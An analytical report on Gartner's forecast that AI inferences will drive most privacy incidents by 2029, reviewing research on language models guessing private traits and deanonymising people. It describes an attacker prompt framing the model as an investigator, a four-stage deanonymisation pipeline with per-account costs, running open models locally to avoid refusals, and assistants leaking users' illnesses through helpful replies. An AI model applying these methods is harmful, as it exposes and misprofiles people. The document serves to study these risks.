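# Gartner's forecast that AI inferences will cause most privacy incidents by 2029

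## What Gartner forecast and what it means by an inference

On 30 July 2026 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2029 most privacy incidents will come from what artificial intelligence (AI) infers about people. In these incidents, an AI system works out something private about a person, such as an illness or a habit, from information that looked harmless. This can happen without anyone stealing or losing a record. The privacy incidents that make the news today are mostly leaks, in which recorded facts reach people who should not have them, as when a thief copies a customer database or a hospital employee emails a list of patients to the wrong address.

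Gartner forecasts that by 2029 most privacy incidents will result from "AI-generated inferences about individuals" rather than "the direct exposure of personally identifiable information". The latter is an American term for data that points to a particular person, such as a name or a passport number. Bart Willemsen, the analyst who presented the forecast, calls this a shift "from data exposure to insight exposure". Gartner's profile page, *Bart Willemsen*, lists eleven years as a privacy and security officer at Connexxion and three at Transdev, both public-transport companies. He now covers cybersecurity leadership, cyber risk and the governance of AI.

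Gartner argues that organisations are storing less personal data because of regulation and cost, while attackers have gained access to AI. Attackers can use it to extract sensitive attributes, such as health conditions, from data that looks innocuous, records without names, or figures that describe only whole groups. Willemsen adds that such attacks often evade the usual detection tools.

Gartner also tells security chiefs to govern what their own AI systems conclude about people. It expects spending on data integrity to match spending on data confidentiality by 2028, as companies respond to inaccurate, biased or unauthorised profiles. So the forecast seems to cover both a criminal who guesses a target's illness and a shop whose own software guesses a customer's. Including companies' own inferences matters for any count of incidents, because one company's software can draw conclusions about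 millions of people.

### What Gartner sells

Gartner is based in Stamford, Connecticut, and sells research, conferences and consulting, mainly to senior executives. Gartner (2026) reported revenue of $6.5 billion for 2025. In the last quarter of that year, the Insights division, which sells access to the firm's research and analysts, brought in $1,283 million of the firm's $1,753 million in revenue, or 73 per cent. Conferences earned $286 million and consulting $134 million.

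The July release ends with an advertisement for Gartner's security and risk summits, the first of which opened in São Paulo five days later. The Next Web's article *Your next privacy breach might not leak any data at all* notes that Gartner sells the research behind the forecast and seats at its conferences. Gartner sells advice about the risk to the same executives it warns. This commercial interest is a good reason to ask what evidence Gartner gives for the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

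### What the release leaves out

The forecast is worded too loosely for anyone to judge at the end of 2029 whether it came true. One reason is that Gartner does not define a privacy incident, and there is no agreed definition. A narrow definition would include only the security failures that companies report to regulators, while a broad one would include any event that harms or threatens someone's privacy, even if nobody notices. RadarFirst, a company that sells software for managing privacy incidents, leans towards a broad definition. It says the AI-related events that now need review include cases where a system infers a sensitive attribute, produces false information about someone or reads data beyond its intended limits, as well as automated decisions that affect privacy.

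It is also unclear whether to count events or people, and the choice can reverse the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves steal 1,000 databases in a year, each holding records on 5,000 people, while 20 retailers each run software that guesses the illnesses of a million customers. Exposures then lead by 1,000 to 20 if we count events, but inferences lead by 20 million to 5 million if we count people.

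"Most" also asks for more than it may seem to. Some privacy incidents are neither exposures nor inferences: a company collects data without permission, say, or ignores a request to delete it. Let *I* stand for the number of incidents that come from AI inferences, *E* for exposures and *O* for all others. The forecast holds only if

*I* > *E* + *O*.

If there were 40 inferences, 35 exposures and 25 other incidents, inferences would outnumber exposures but still fall short of a majority. The date is also ambiguous, because "by 2029" could mean during that year or before it begins. That is a large difference in a forecast that looks about three years ahead.

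Gartner does not estimate what share of privacy incidents AI inferences cause now, so readers cannot tell how large a change it is predicting. If the share in 2026 were 40 per cent, a modest increase would take it past half, but if it were 1 per cent, it would have to grow more than fiftyfold. Gartner also writes that the change "will" happen without giving a probability, so its analysts could think the odds are slightly better than even or be nearly certain. Gartner does not say whether it based the forecast on a survey, incident records, a model or its analysts' judgement.

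Gartner gives more support for its claims in some other releases. In April 2026 Gartner (2026) put the privacy fines of US states at $3.425 billion for 2025 and included a chart of the fines to support its expectation that the trend would accelerate through 2028. In a release on cybersecurity trends for 2026, Gartner cited a survey of 175 employees, gave the months it ran, and named the report where clients could read more. The July release includes no such figure for privacy incidents and no reference to a client report.

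Gartner may have published fuller research behind its paywall. The nearest candidate is *Hype Cycle for Privacy, 2026*, a client report by Willemsen, Bernard Woo and Nader Henein dated 15 July 2026, about two weeks before the forecast. RadarFirst cites the report to advertise its own inclusion as a vendor. Neither RadarFirst nor Gartner's release connects the report with the forecast, so the link is a guess based on the subject, the author and the date. Gartner usually shows outsiders very little of such documents. For example, the public gets only a two-sentence summary of the privacy report *プライバシー保護の現状* (roughly, "The current state of privacy protection"; Isoda and Yano, 2025) and a form for contacting the sales staff.

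Gartner states in a standing notice that its research publications are opinions and should not be taken as statements of fact. The notice covers everything Gartner publishes, so it reveals little about any one forecast, but the description fits this one. Gartner has made public an experienced specialist's opinion and the reasons for it, but no measurements.

### How the press received it

Most outlets that covered the forecast repeated it without asking for those measurements. The Indian news agency IANS carried it the next day and attributed it to a "report", though it came from a Gartner press release. IT-Online, a South African trade site, reprinted the release almost word for word. In Spain, Bollero's column *La IA pone patas arriba la privacidad* (2026) took the forecast as a sign that AI is turning privacy upside down.

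Some coverage stated the forecast more strongly than Gartner did. Compare the Cloud's *Gartner: AI Inference Will Drive Most Privacy Breaches by 2029* replaced "incidents" with "breaches" in its headline. A breach ordinarily implies a security failure, but an inference can occur without one. The article also says Gartner quantified the trend, though the only quantity in the forecast is the word "most".

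Business leaders welcomed the idea in comments that Bhushan (2026) gathered from founders and executives of technology companies for *Why Inference Governance has Become More Crucial For Enterprises*. Several called unintended conclusions a bigger risk than leaked or stolen data. Nishant Das of Cheerio AI described "unintended synthesis", in which a model combines dozens of harmless signals from separate systems into something sensitive. The comments show that the worry makes sense to people who build such systems, but they are weak evidence about frequency. None of the executives reports how often it happens, and some present good governance as a selling point for their own companies. Das's examples also go beyond privacy, since they include a model inferring a firm's commercial strategy, which is a business secret, as well as one inferring that a particular employee is about to resign.

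The most sceptical account came from The Next Web, which called a claim about most privacy incidents by a given year "easy to state and hard to prove". It still accepted the underlying worry, because researchers have shown for years that models can guess private traits and identify anonymous people. But one of its examples shows how easily exposure can be confused with inference. It mentions private conversations with AI chatbots that ended up in search engines as a case of quiet, accidental exposure. An AI product was involved, but the users' own words became public and nobody inferred anything, so anyone counting incidents for Gartner's forecast would have to count this as an exposure.

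### Inference and exposure

An exposure is the disclosure, theft or loss of data already recorded about a person. An inference is a conclusion about a person that someone or some system draws from other data. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) writes that AI finds patterns in large collections of data, so that pieces of ordinary personal data, once combined, reveal sensitive facts that nobody disclosed.

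Gartner's argument covers both correct and incorrect inferences. When Willemsen writes that AI can "reconstruct" personal insights, he means correct inferences, which expose private facts. Gartner also discusses inaccurate and biased profiles, which lead people to treat someone according to false information. For example, if an employer correctly infers that a woman is pregnant, she loses control of a private fact. If she isn't pregnant, the inference reveals no secret, but she may still miss a promotion because of it. Estimating the harm from exposure requires knowing how accurate AI is, while estimating the harm from false profiles requires knowing how often people act on AI output without checking it.

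People also use the word "inference" for several different operations. *Attribute inference* means working out a trait that a person did not state, such as age, home town or illness. A language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, might work out from someone's remarks about school, local weather and a favourite tram line that the writer is a man in his forties who lives in Melbourne. This is the operation Gartner describes most directly, when it writes of extracting sensitive attributes.

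In *re-identification*, by contrast, the traits are known and the name is missing. For example, a hospital publishes records without names, and someone compares the birth date, sex and postcode in one record with a public register until only one person fits. Everything else in the record, including the diagnosis, can then be linked to that person. Gartner mentions this risk in its advice, so it presumably means to count such cases.

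*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the data used to train an AI model. A model often fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so an attacker can feed it a record and compare its confidence with its confidence on records that weren't in the training data. Clearly higher confidence suggests that the record was in the training set. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, finding that a person's record was included effectively reveals their diagnosis. It is doubtful that Gartner's phrase "AI-generated inferences" covers this, because the AI model is the target of the attack and the attacker may draw the inference with ordinary statistics.

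The *gathering of scattered public facts* need not involve inference. Someone might collect a person's employer from one page, a photograph of their house from another and the name of their children's school from a third. The danger comes from having these facts together. Cynthia Overby of the software company Rocket Software, quoted in Compare the Cloud's article on the forecast, describes a similar threat, in which hackers use AI to map an organisation's structure, identify its administrators, trace who trusts whom and fill in the gaps, all without entering a database. Her example includes both gathering, such as collecting administrators' names from public pages, and inference, which is how the hackers fill in the gaps.

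### Three cases on the line

Three short examples show how far these definitions can sort real events.

If a thief breaks into a clinic's computer and copies a file which states that a patient has diabetes, the incident is an exposure. It is still an exposure if the thief used AI to write the email that tricked a nurse into giving up a password, because the AI helped to get the record but concluded nothing about the patient. If the thief then runs the file through a language model and learns something that no doctor wrote down, for instance that the patient probably drinks heavily, the incident includes both an exposure and an inference. Gartner's sentence classifies incidents by what they "result" from, but gives no rule for an event with two causes.

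A supermarket's software might notice that a shopper buys sugar-free food, foot cream and glucose tablets, and mark her as a likely diabetic. No one has stolen any data, but the software has inferred an illness, perhaps wrongly, since she may be shopping for her father. This is the clearest example of what Gartner has in mind. If a thief then stole the supermarket's list of likely diabetics, the theft would expose data that the software had inferred. Such mixed cases can occur more often as companies store more inferences, and the role of inference won't show up in a count that classifies every theft as exposure.

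In the third case, a man asks an AI assistant to find out where a former colleague lives, and the assistant finds her address in the minutes of a residents' association. The assistant repeated a fact it had read, so it neither inferred where she lives nor caused a new leak from a protected system, although the result may frighten her more than a stolen password would. If no page gives the address and the assistant works it out from the view in a holiday photograph and the start of her published running routes, it has made an inference. Many searches will fall between these two. For example, the assistant makes a small inference when it decides that the "J. Okafor" in the minutes is the Joy Okafor who once worked with the man.

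A workable rule is to count something as an inference only if the private fact appears in none of the sources. This rule excludes the search through the minutes but includes the running routes. The choice of rule has a large effect on how likely Gartner's forecast is to come true. People look each other up constantly, so counting every troubling search with an AI tool would come much closer to a majority than counting only facts that a system had to work out.

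### The argument in four premises

Gartner does not set its case out as a formal argument, but the forecast depends on four claims:

1. AI can infer private facts about people from data that looks harmless.
2. Attackers and organisations use AI to do so.
3. Such inferences count as privacy incidents, and someone records them.
4. They will outnumber exposures by 2029, partly because organisations hold less personal data.

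The forecast depends on all four premises, so a reader can be fairly confident in each and still doubt the forecast. If they thought each premise 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, they would put the chance that all four hold at 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

The first premise concerns attackers' ability, which researchers can test by giving a model ordinary data and comparing its guesses with the truth. The second concerns their behaviour. A technique that works well in a laboratory may still attract few criminals if a stolen password gets them what they want more easily. Gartner's statement that access to AI lets attackers carry out inference-based attacks concerns the first premise, and its release describes no actual case.

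Gartner's own reasoning casts doubt on the third premise. Willemsen calls inferences "difficult to detect, explain and mitigate". The Next Web explains that an ordinary breach leaves a trail, such as a stolen file or an alert, but an inferred conclusion does not. The difficulty of detection that makes inferences dangerous would also keep them out of the statistics. Inferences could then cause most privacy incidents by 2029 but not most of the recorded ones, and the forecast could only be checked against the records.

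The fourth premise contains the comparison and the date. It is slightly too weak to support the word "most", which requires inferences to outnumber exposures and all other incidents combined. Gartner's supporting reason is that organisations store less personal data than before, though it gives no figure for the decline. With less to steal, thieves may achieve fewer exposures and turn to inference instead. But attackers can also draw inferences from stored data, and Gartner itself advises companies to collect less of it so that attackers have less to work with. The decline therefore supports the forecast only if it reduces exposures faster than it reduces the data available for inference, or if attackers can find enough data elsewhere, in posts, purchases and public pages that no single organisation controls.

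## How well AI guesses private traits from ordinary data

Gartner's first premise is that AI can infer private facts about people from data that looks harmless. Inferring a trait that someone never stated takes few steps. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a post whose writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall crowded before Maghrib, and paying 28 for karak and snacks. The writer also remembers watching the opening of the Asian Games in 2010 after getting home from school.

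An attacker puts the post between two pieces of fixed text that tell a language model to act as an investigator and guess the writer's traits. The model links clues in the post to what it learned in training. Karak is a milky tea popular in the Gulf, the Industrial Area is a district of Doha, and 28 is a believable price in Qatari riyals, so the writer probably lives in Qatar. Each clue is weak alone, since people drink karak in Dubai too, but few places fit all of them. Someone who was at school in 2010 is now about 30, and someone who tells the time by Maghrib, the sunset prayer, is probably Muslim. The model returns a value for each trait, or a ranked list such as Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain.

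Guessing traits with a language model takes much less work than older methods. Researchers used to need many texts by writers of known age to train software to guess age, and another set by writers of known income to train it to guess income. A language model has already learned these associations from its general training, so an attacker only has to write an instruction.

Those associations include stereotypes. In the same example, Makhlouf and colleagues list "male" among the likely guesses because having roadside tea and snacks is more common among men in the region. That is much weaker evidence than the name of a Doha district, yet both guesses have the same form, a trait and a value.

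To measure how often such guesses are right, let *t*(*u*) be the text that person *u* wrote and *y*(*u*, *a*) the true value of trait *a* for that person. The model sees only *t*(*u*) and produces a guess, *g*(*u*, *a*). Its accuracy on one trait is

accuracy(*a*) = (number of people for whom *g*(*u*, *a*) = *y*(*u*, *a*)) ÷ (number of people tested on *a*).

An overall score either averages these figures across traits or pools every guess about every person. The score can also depend heavily on how close a guess must be to count as correct, for instance whether "Spain" is right for someone from Seville, and on whom researchers test. Leaving out people whose writing contains no clues will raise the score.

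*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad test of how well large language models guess private traits. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right on its first guess for 85.5 per cent of the traits scored in 520 Reddit profiles. The researchers scored only traits that human labellers could infer from the profiles with reasonable certainty, so the figure does not show how often GPT-4 would be right about Reddit users in general.

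### Tests on people's own records

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) avoided that selection by asking people about themselves. They paid online workers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to flag messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages. The same model then read the remaining messages of 1,057 users and guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket.

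Zaman and Garimella report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the guesses made that are correct. Recall is the share of all the people in a group whom the model correctly found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

so a model can't score well by doing well on only one of them. When the model guessed "woman" it was right 76 per cent of the time, but it found only half of the women, which gives an F1 of about 0.61. For men the F1 was 0.84. Weighting the two by the number of women and men gives 0.76 for gender as a whole. The table compares the weighted scores with two simpler methods.

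| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | XGBoost, a conventional prediction program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Llama 3.3 clearly beat both methods on country and gender but barely improved on XGBoost on age. Country, the trait it guessed best, is the least secret of the three. Many Brazilians were identifiable because they wrote in Portuguese. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names before the test. When the model reached the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5 per cent of a person's messages.

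These scores come from a model released in late 2024. Today's much stronger models would probably guess better, unless their makers had trained them to refuse. Attackers can avoid refusals by running an open model on their own machines, and even quite small models can guess private traits. Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 525 synthetic examples. Larger models usually guessed better than smaller ones in the same family, but size was a poor guide across families. For example, Google's Gemma 4, with 12 billion parameters, beat Alibaba's Qwen3, with 14 billion.

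Results for more sensitive traits were mixed. Zaman and Garimella also had search and viewing histories from Google and YouTube for 212 of the Indian participants. YouTube searches predicted religion best, with an F1 of 0.83, and ChatGPT histories predicted education best, with an F1 of 0.78. No source scored above 0.62 for income or 0.52 for how the person voted.

Anyone who holds an unfiltered chat history may not need to infer much. Llama 3.3 found personal information in 34.5 per cent of the donors' 1.24 million messages, and more than half of those messages were about work and education, habits or mood. Inference matters most when someone has removed explicit personal statements or the writer avoided making them.

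People's writing about other subjects can reveal their political allegiance even when they are careful not to mention it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o non-political posts by Americans and asked whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat. Random guessing would give an F1 of 0.5. The model reached 0.685 for users of a debating site, who had stated their party, and 0.799 for Reddit users. Posts about religion revealed more than posts about sport or music, and mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift were among the useful clues. The Reddit score probably overstates how well the model would do on typical users, because the researchers chose people whose comments were popular in a Republican or Democratic forum, and people with weaker loyalties should be harder to classify.

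*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also identifies the posts behind each guess. The system turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts, such as a part-time job and a tight budget, then searches the network for evidence about one trait at a time. It guessed 86.7 per cent of traits correctly on SynthPAI, a set of made-up people, and 84.6 per cent on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit histories. A plain prompt of the kind Staab and colleagues used scored higher, at 88.7 and 92.1 per cent, although it failed on seven PANDORA users whose histories were too long for the model to read at once.

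Both figures should be discounted somewhat. According to *SPARC* (2026), SynthPAI's creators had language models play invented people and write more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments. They checked the conclusions against real data, but a model may still find it easier to spot clues that another model planted. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) similarly objects that earlier profiling tests often used tidy, selected material, whereas most of what people do online has little to do with their personal traits. PANDORA, with 93,591 comments by 208 real users, partly meets this objection, but Khan and colleagues tested only age and sex on it. They also scored guesses generously, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age and allowing the right country to count for a city.

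For a typical guess about a PANDORA user, the system cited about 3 per cent of that person's posts as evidence. Given only the cited posts, GPT-4o recovered the trait 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent for the same number of random posts. Khan and colleagues then deleted the cited posts for 30 users whose traits the system had guessed correctly and ran it again. It still guessed correctly 73.3 per cent of the time. A few posts therefore contain much of the evidence, but people repeat themselves, so the rest of a long history often includes other posts that reveal the same trait.

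AI can also guess traits from data that people don't think of as describing themselves. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), models matched or beat human judges at guessing traits from the adverts a person saw, though both struggled with income. *MultiPriv* (2025) covers more than 50 models that read images, and attributes the risk mainly to their reasoning about what pictures show, and less to their ability to recognise it. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 traits from a single conversation.

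### Clues in an assistant's replies

An AI assistant can reveal private information through a helpful answer. Suppose a colleague who books hotels asks a user what she needs, and her assistant answers for her. The assistant has records of her diabetes, so it requests a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The colleague can easily guess that she has diabetes, even though the assistant never mentions it.

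Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, tested how often this happens. They invented ten users, gave each assistant records that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble, and sent it routine requests about travel, meals and meetings. They scored only requests that the assistant could fulfil without the sensitive records. A second model then read the reply and made up to three guesses about the user. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted how often the second model named the same trait when the assistant had no sensitive records.

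With ordinary instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the trait outright in 10.3 per cent of cases, and the second model could infer it in 40.8 per cent. When Huang and colleagues told the assistants to share only the personal details that the recipient needed, three of the five assistants named the trait in less than 1 per cent of cases. The second model could still infer it in 25.2 per cent of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol, 16.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 16.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

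Removing the trait's name from the stored records made almost no difference. For GPT-6.1 Sol, under the same privacy instruction, the second model's first guess was right in 21.0 per cent of cases before the removal and 20.6 per cent after. The assistant can still work out what to ask for from a tax record that lists insulin and glucose monitors, even after someone deletes the word "diabetes".

These percentages overstate the risk from any one message, because Huang and colleagues generated five replies per case and counted a leak if even one gave the trait away. The recipient was also a model told to look for secrets, and a busy hotel clerk may notice less. A reply counted as naming the trait only if it contained a listed term, such as "diabetic" or "Jewish", while mentioning insulin or asking for a certified kosher meal counted as a clue. Most readers would say such a reply more or less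 states the trait, so part of the gap between naming and inferring comes from the word list.

### Whom the models get wrong

A model can have a respectable average score and still fail almost completely on some groups. In Zaman and Garimella's test, Llama 3.3 correctly identified only half of the 360 women and took 165 of them for men. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. It correctly identified 95 per cent of the Indians but only 53 per cent of the Pakistanis, many of whom it placed in the United States or Britain.

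Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions. The model treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and modern interests as a sign of youth. It is therefore likely to misclassify a woman who asks about Linux or a man of 60 who asks about 3D modelling software. The participants were younger and more at ease with technology than their countries' populations, so the error rates may differ elsewhere. More important for this argument, the errors affect people who don't fit the stereotypes, and collecting more of their messages may only add more of the evidence that led to the wrong guess.

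Other errors come from mistaking whom the data describes. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a system found photographs of a user standing next to a horse and concluded that the user might own or often ride one. Inferences of this kind are sometimes true of someone close to the user instead, so a wrong guess about the user can still reveal something about a friend who never agreed to share anything.

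Models also guess at personal details when they have very little information. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for text such as a dating profile, a gift idea or a description of the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of the claims about the person went beyond what the facts supported. Unsupported claims can still be true, and asking a model to describe a flat it knows nothing about encourages it to make up details. The greater danger is that an assistant may save its inventions as facts. In a small trial with two invented people, most of the models steadily added inferred traits to their stored profiles, and those that added the most rarely removed any.

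When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence in its guesses from 1 to 5, the guesses with the lowest rating were close to chance, while those with the highest scored above 0.8. A blackmailer or an advertiser could therefore discard the doubtful guesses and keep a smaller, more accurate list. But models' self-assessments are a bad basis for choosing between models. Sun and colleagues found that models that reported making fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, though with only 12 models that pattern is uncertain.

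### Rare traits and false alarms

Most of these tests concern traits that everyone has, such as age, gender or country. But most people don't have any particular illness, so even a good classifier (a program that sorts people into groups) produces more false alarms than correct finds.

Suppose a condition affects 1 per cent of 100,000 people. A classifier catches 90 per cent of those who have it and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who don't. The results look like this:

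| | Have the condition | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 people flagged, about 15 per cent, have the condition, even though the classifier correctly classifies about 95 per cent of the whole population. A program that classified everyone as healthy would be correct for 99 per cent of people but miss everyone with the condition. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for rare traits, and the high scores for common traits don't carry over to them.

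The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common the condition is. If it affected 10 per cent of people, the same classifier would flag 9,000 correctly and 4,500 wrongly, so two thirds of its flags would be right. If it affected 1 per cent, the classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half of its flags to be right.

A list that is 15 per cent correct is far less reliable than a stolen medical file, but some people would still pay for it because those on it are about 15 times as likely to have the condition as people in general. An advertiser loses little by showing a treatment to 4,950 healthy people, and a fraudster loses little by emailing them. An employer or insurer who treats the list as fact would harm far more healthy people than sick ones.

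### Whether a wrong guess harms privacy

On one view, privacy is control over true facts about oneself. By that definition, the 4,950 people have lost no privacy, because a false guess reveals no fact about them. The guess may be unfair or insulting, and the law might treat it as discrimination or defamation, but on this view those are different wrongs from a breach of privacy.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) instead describes privacy as protection against harm from the use of personal data. Asked how companies or others might use their demographic or personality data, participants expected harms such as stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but they were much less inclined to see the data itself as private. On this view, a wrong guess can harm privacy as much as a right one, because either way someone has used a person's data to judge them.

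The second view also has a practical reason behind it, because people often have to reveal the truth to correct a false guess, or else live with a false reputation. A worker whose employer wrongly marks her as seriously ill may have to show her medical records to clear herself, and a man whom an app wrongly labels as gay may have to discuss his private life to deny it.

Zaman and Garimella describe two kinds of harm. People who fit the model's assumptions lose privacy because it guesses their traits correctly, while people who don't fit are assigned a false identity. A female engineer, for example, may see adverts or job offers meant for someone else and never learn why. This is plausible, but the researchers measured only the guesses, not how companies used them.

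More accurate models would reduce the harm from wrong guesses but increase the harm from correct ones. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) calls reliance on accuracy as the main safeguard an "accuracy trap". For example, a lender might correctly infer an illness from accurate purchase records and refuse a loan, and the customer would have no grounds for complaint under rules that only require data to be accurate.

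Gartner seems to want wrong inferences counted as well as right ones. In the example above, one run of the classifier affects 900 people if only correct inferences count, and 5,850 if false ones count too. A worse classifier would therefore cause more incidents than a better one, and the total could grow without AI getting better at discovering secrets. Counting only correct inferences would avoid this, but somebody would have to check each guess against the truth, which the company that made the guess usually doesn't know.

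## How well AI puts names to anonymous people

Gartner's first premise covers both guessing traits and re-identification, which means putting a name to an anonymous record or text. Researchers showed that re-identification was possible long before language models existed. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from census data that 87 per cent of people in the United States probably had a combination of postcode, birth date and sex that nobody else shared. Many states passed on hospital records that listed these three facts, and Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same facts alongside names, for twenty dollars. Two sexes, five postcodes and a century of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, and the list had only 54,805 voters, so few of them would share one. Golle repeated the calculation with the next census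 in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got a lower figure of 63 per cent.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that people's tastes can identify them too. Netflix had released the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. The researchers compared these with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database and found the records of known users, along with their apparent political preferences. According to Schneier (2007), in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, eight ratings were enough to single out 99 per cent of the records, even if two were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. A few facts, each shared by many people, can together identify one person, a principle that Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, later noted is at least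 60 years old.

To name the person behind a record they have singled out, an attacker also needs a second source that gives names, and often there isn't one. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, describes a test on volunteers who had given their DNA to a research project. About 579 of them had supplied their postcode, birth date and sex, and Sweeney's team named 241, or 42 per cent. The editor of the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007) noted that the researchers behind the Netflix method had at first tried it on a few dozen users of the film website and found strong matches for only two, both with unusual tastes.

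### Why most people stayed anonymous

These attacks worked on data in columns, such as birth dates or star ratings, which a program can compare directly. Most of what people write online isn't in that form. To identify who ran an anonymous Reddit account, an investigator had to read hundreds of comments, note the clues, think of places to search and check each candidate. That could take hours of skilled work, so hardly anyone did it except to catch an important suspect. A woman who wrote about her divorce under a made-up name was safe mainly because nobody would do that much work to identify her.

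Language models can do this reading and searching cheaply. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divide the work into four stages:

1. *Extract.* A model reads a person's posts and lists the facts that might distinguish them, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. *Search.* Software compares this list with the profiles of many candidates and keeps the most similar ones.
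3. *Reason.* A model studies the shortlist, looks for agreements and contradictions, and picks one candidate or none.
4. *Calibrate.* The attacker ranks the matches by how likely they are to be right and drops those below a chosen threshold.

Suppose an anonymous account mentions night shifts as a nurse, a recent move to Leeds and a dislike of wasps near the hives. The search might return a hundred nurses in Leeds. In the reasoning stage, a model could find that one of them appears on a beekeeping club's website and used to work in another city. A stricter threshold in the last stage gives the attacker fewer names, but a larger share of them are right (lower recall, higher precision).

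In one test, Lermen and colleagues used an AI agent, a model that can search the web and decide its own next steps. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts and asked the agent who the person was. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest. This means 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct.

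Each attempt by the agent cost between $1 and $4, so 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000 to $4,000. If a human investigator charged $50 an hour and took four hours per account, both invented but modest figures, the same work would cost $200,000. A human could have found the same clues, so the biggest change is the price.

A second test measured how much the stages contribute. The researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The table shows the share of people matched correctly when the threshold was set for 90 or 99 per cent precision.

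| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted to jobs, skills and places | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search with a language model's summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, followed by reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, recall rose from about 1 of 987 people to about 445. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports recall of 33.0 per cent for what seems to be the same test. The comparison also favours the new method, since Narayanan and Shmatikov designed theirs for film ratings. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users only by the films they discussed, the older method found almost nobody at 99 per cent precision, and the new one found only 2.8 per cent of users.

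Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on people who were really anonymous. The AI company Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 in which scientists had discussed their past research. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 to be right and 2 to conflict with the interview. They had no list of true identities to check against, so the 9 matches are only probable. These matches amount to 27 per cent of the 33 interviews and 7 per cent of all 125.

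### Why real targets are harder

Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide, so even with the link removed, their posts can still mention an employer, which a careful whistleblower would avoid doing. The researchers also left in universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues, because none of these identifies the user on its own. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. Their results on Reddit also varied with the kind of user. The agent named 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life, but only 9 of 36 who asked for career advice, many of whom wrote about software jobs in general terms.

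Identifying someone also gets harder as the number of candidates grows, though less than one might expect. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45 per cent with a million.

A bigger problem for the attacker is that many targets have no match to find. A person may have no LinkedIn page, or no second account. In most of the tests every target had a match, so the program could go wrong only by choosing the wrong one. In practice it can also put a name to someone who isn't among the candidates at all. Let π be the share of targets who have a match, *R* the share of those whom the program matches correctly, and *W* the share whom it matches to the wrong person. Let *F* be the share of targets *without* a match for whom it names somebody anyway. In this notation, the formula that Lermen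 and colleagues derive is

precision = π*R* ÷ (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*).

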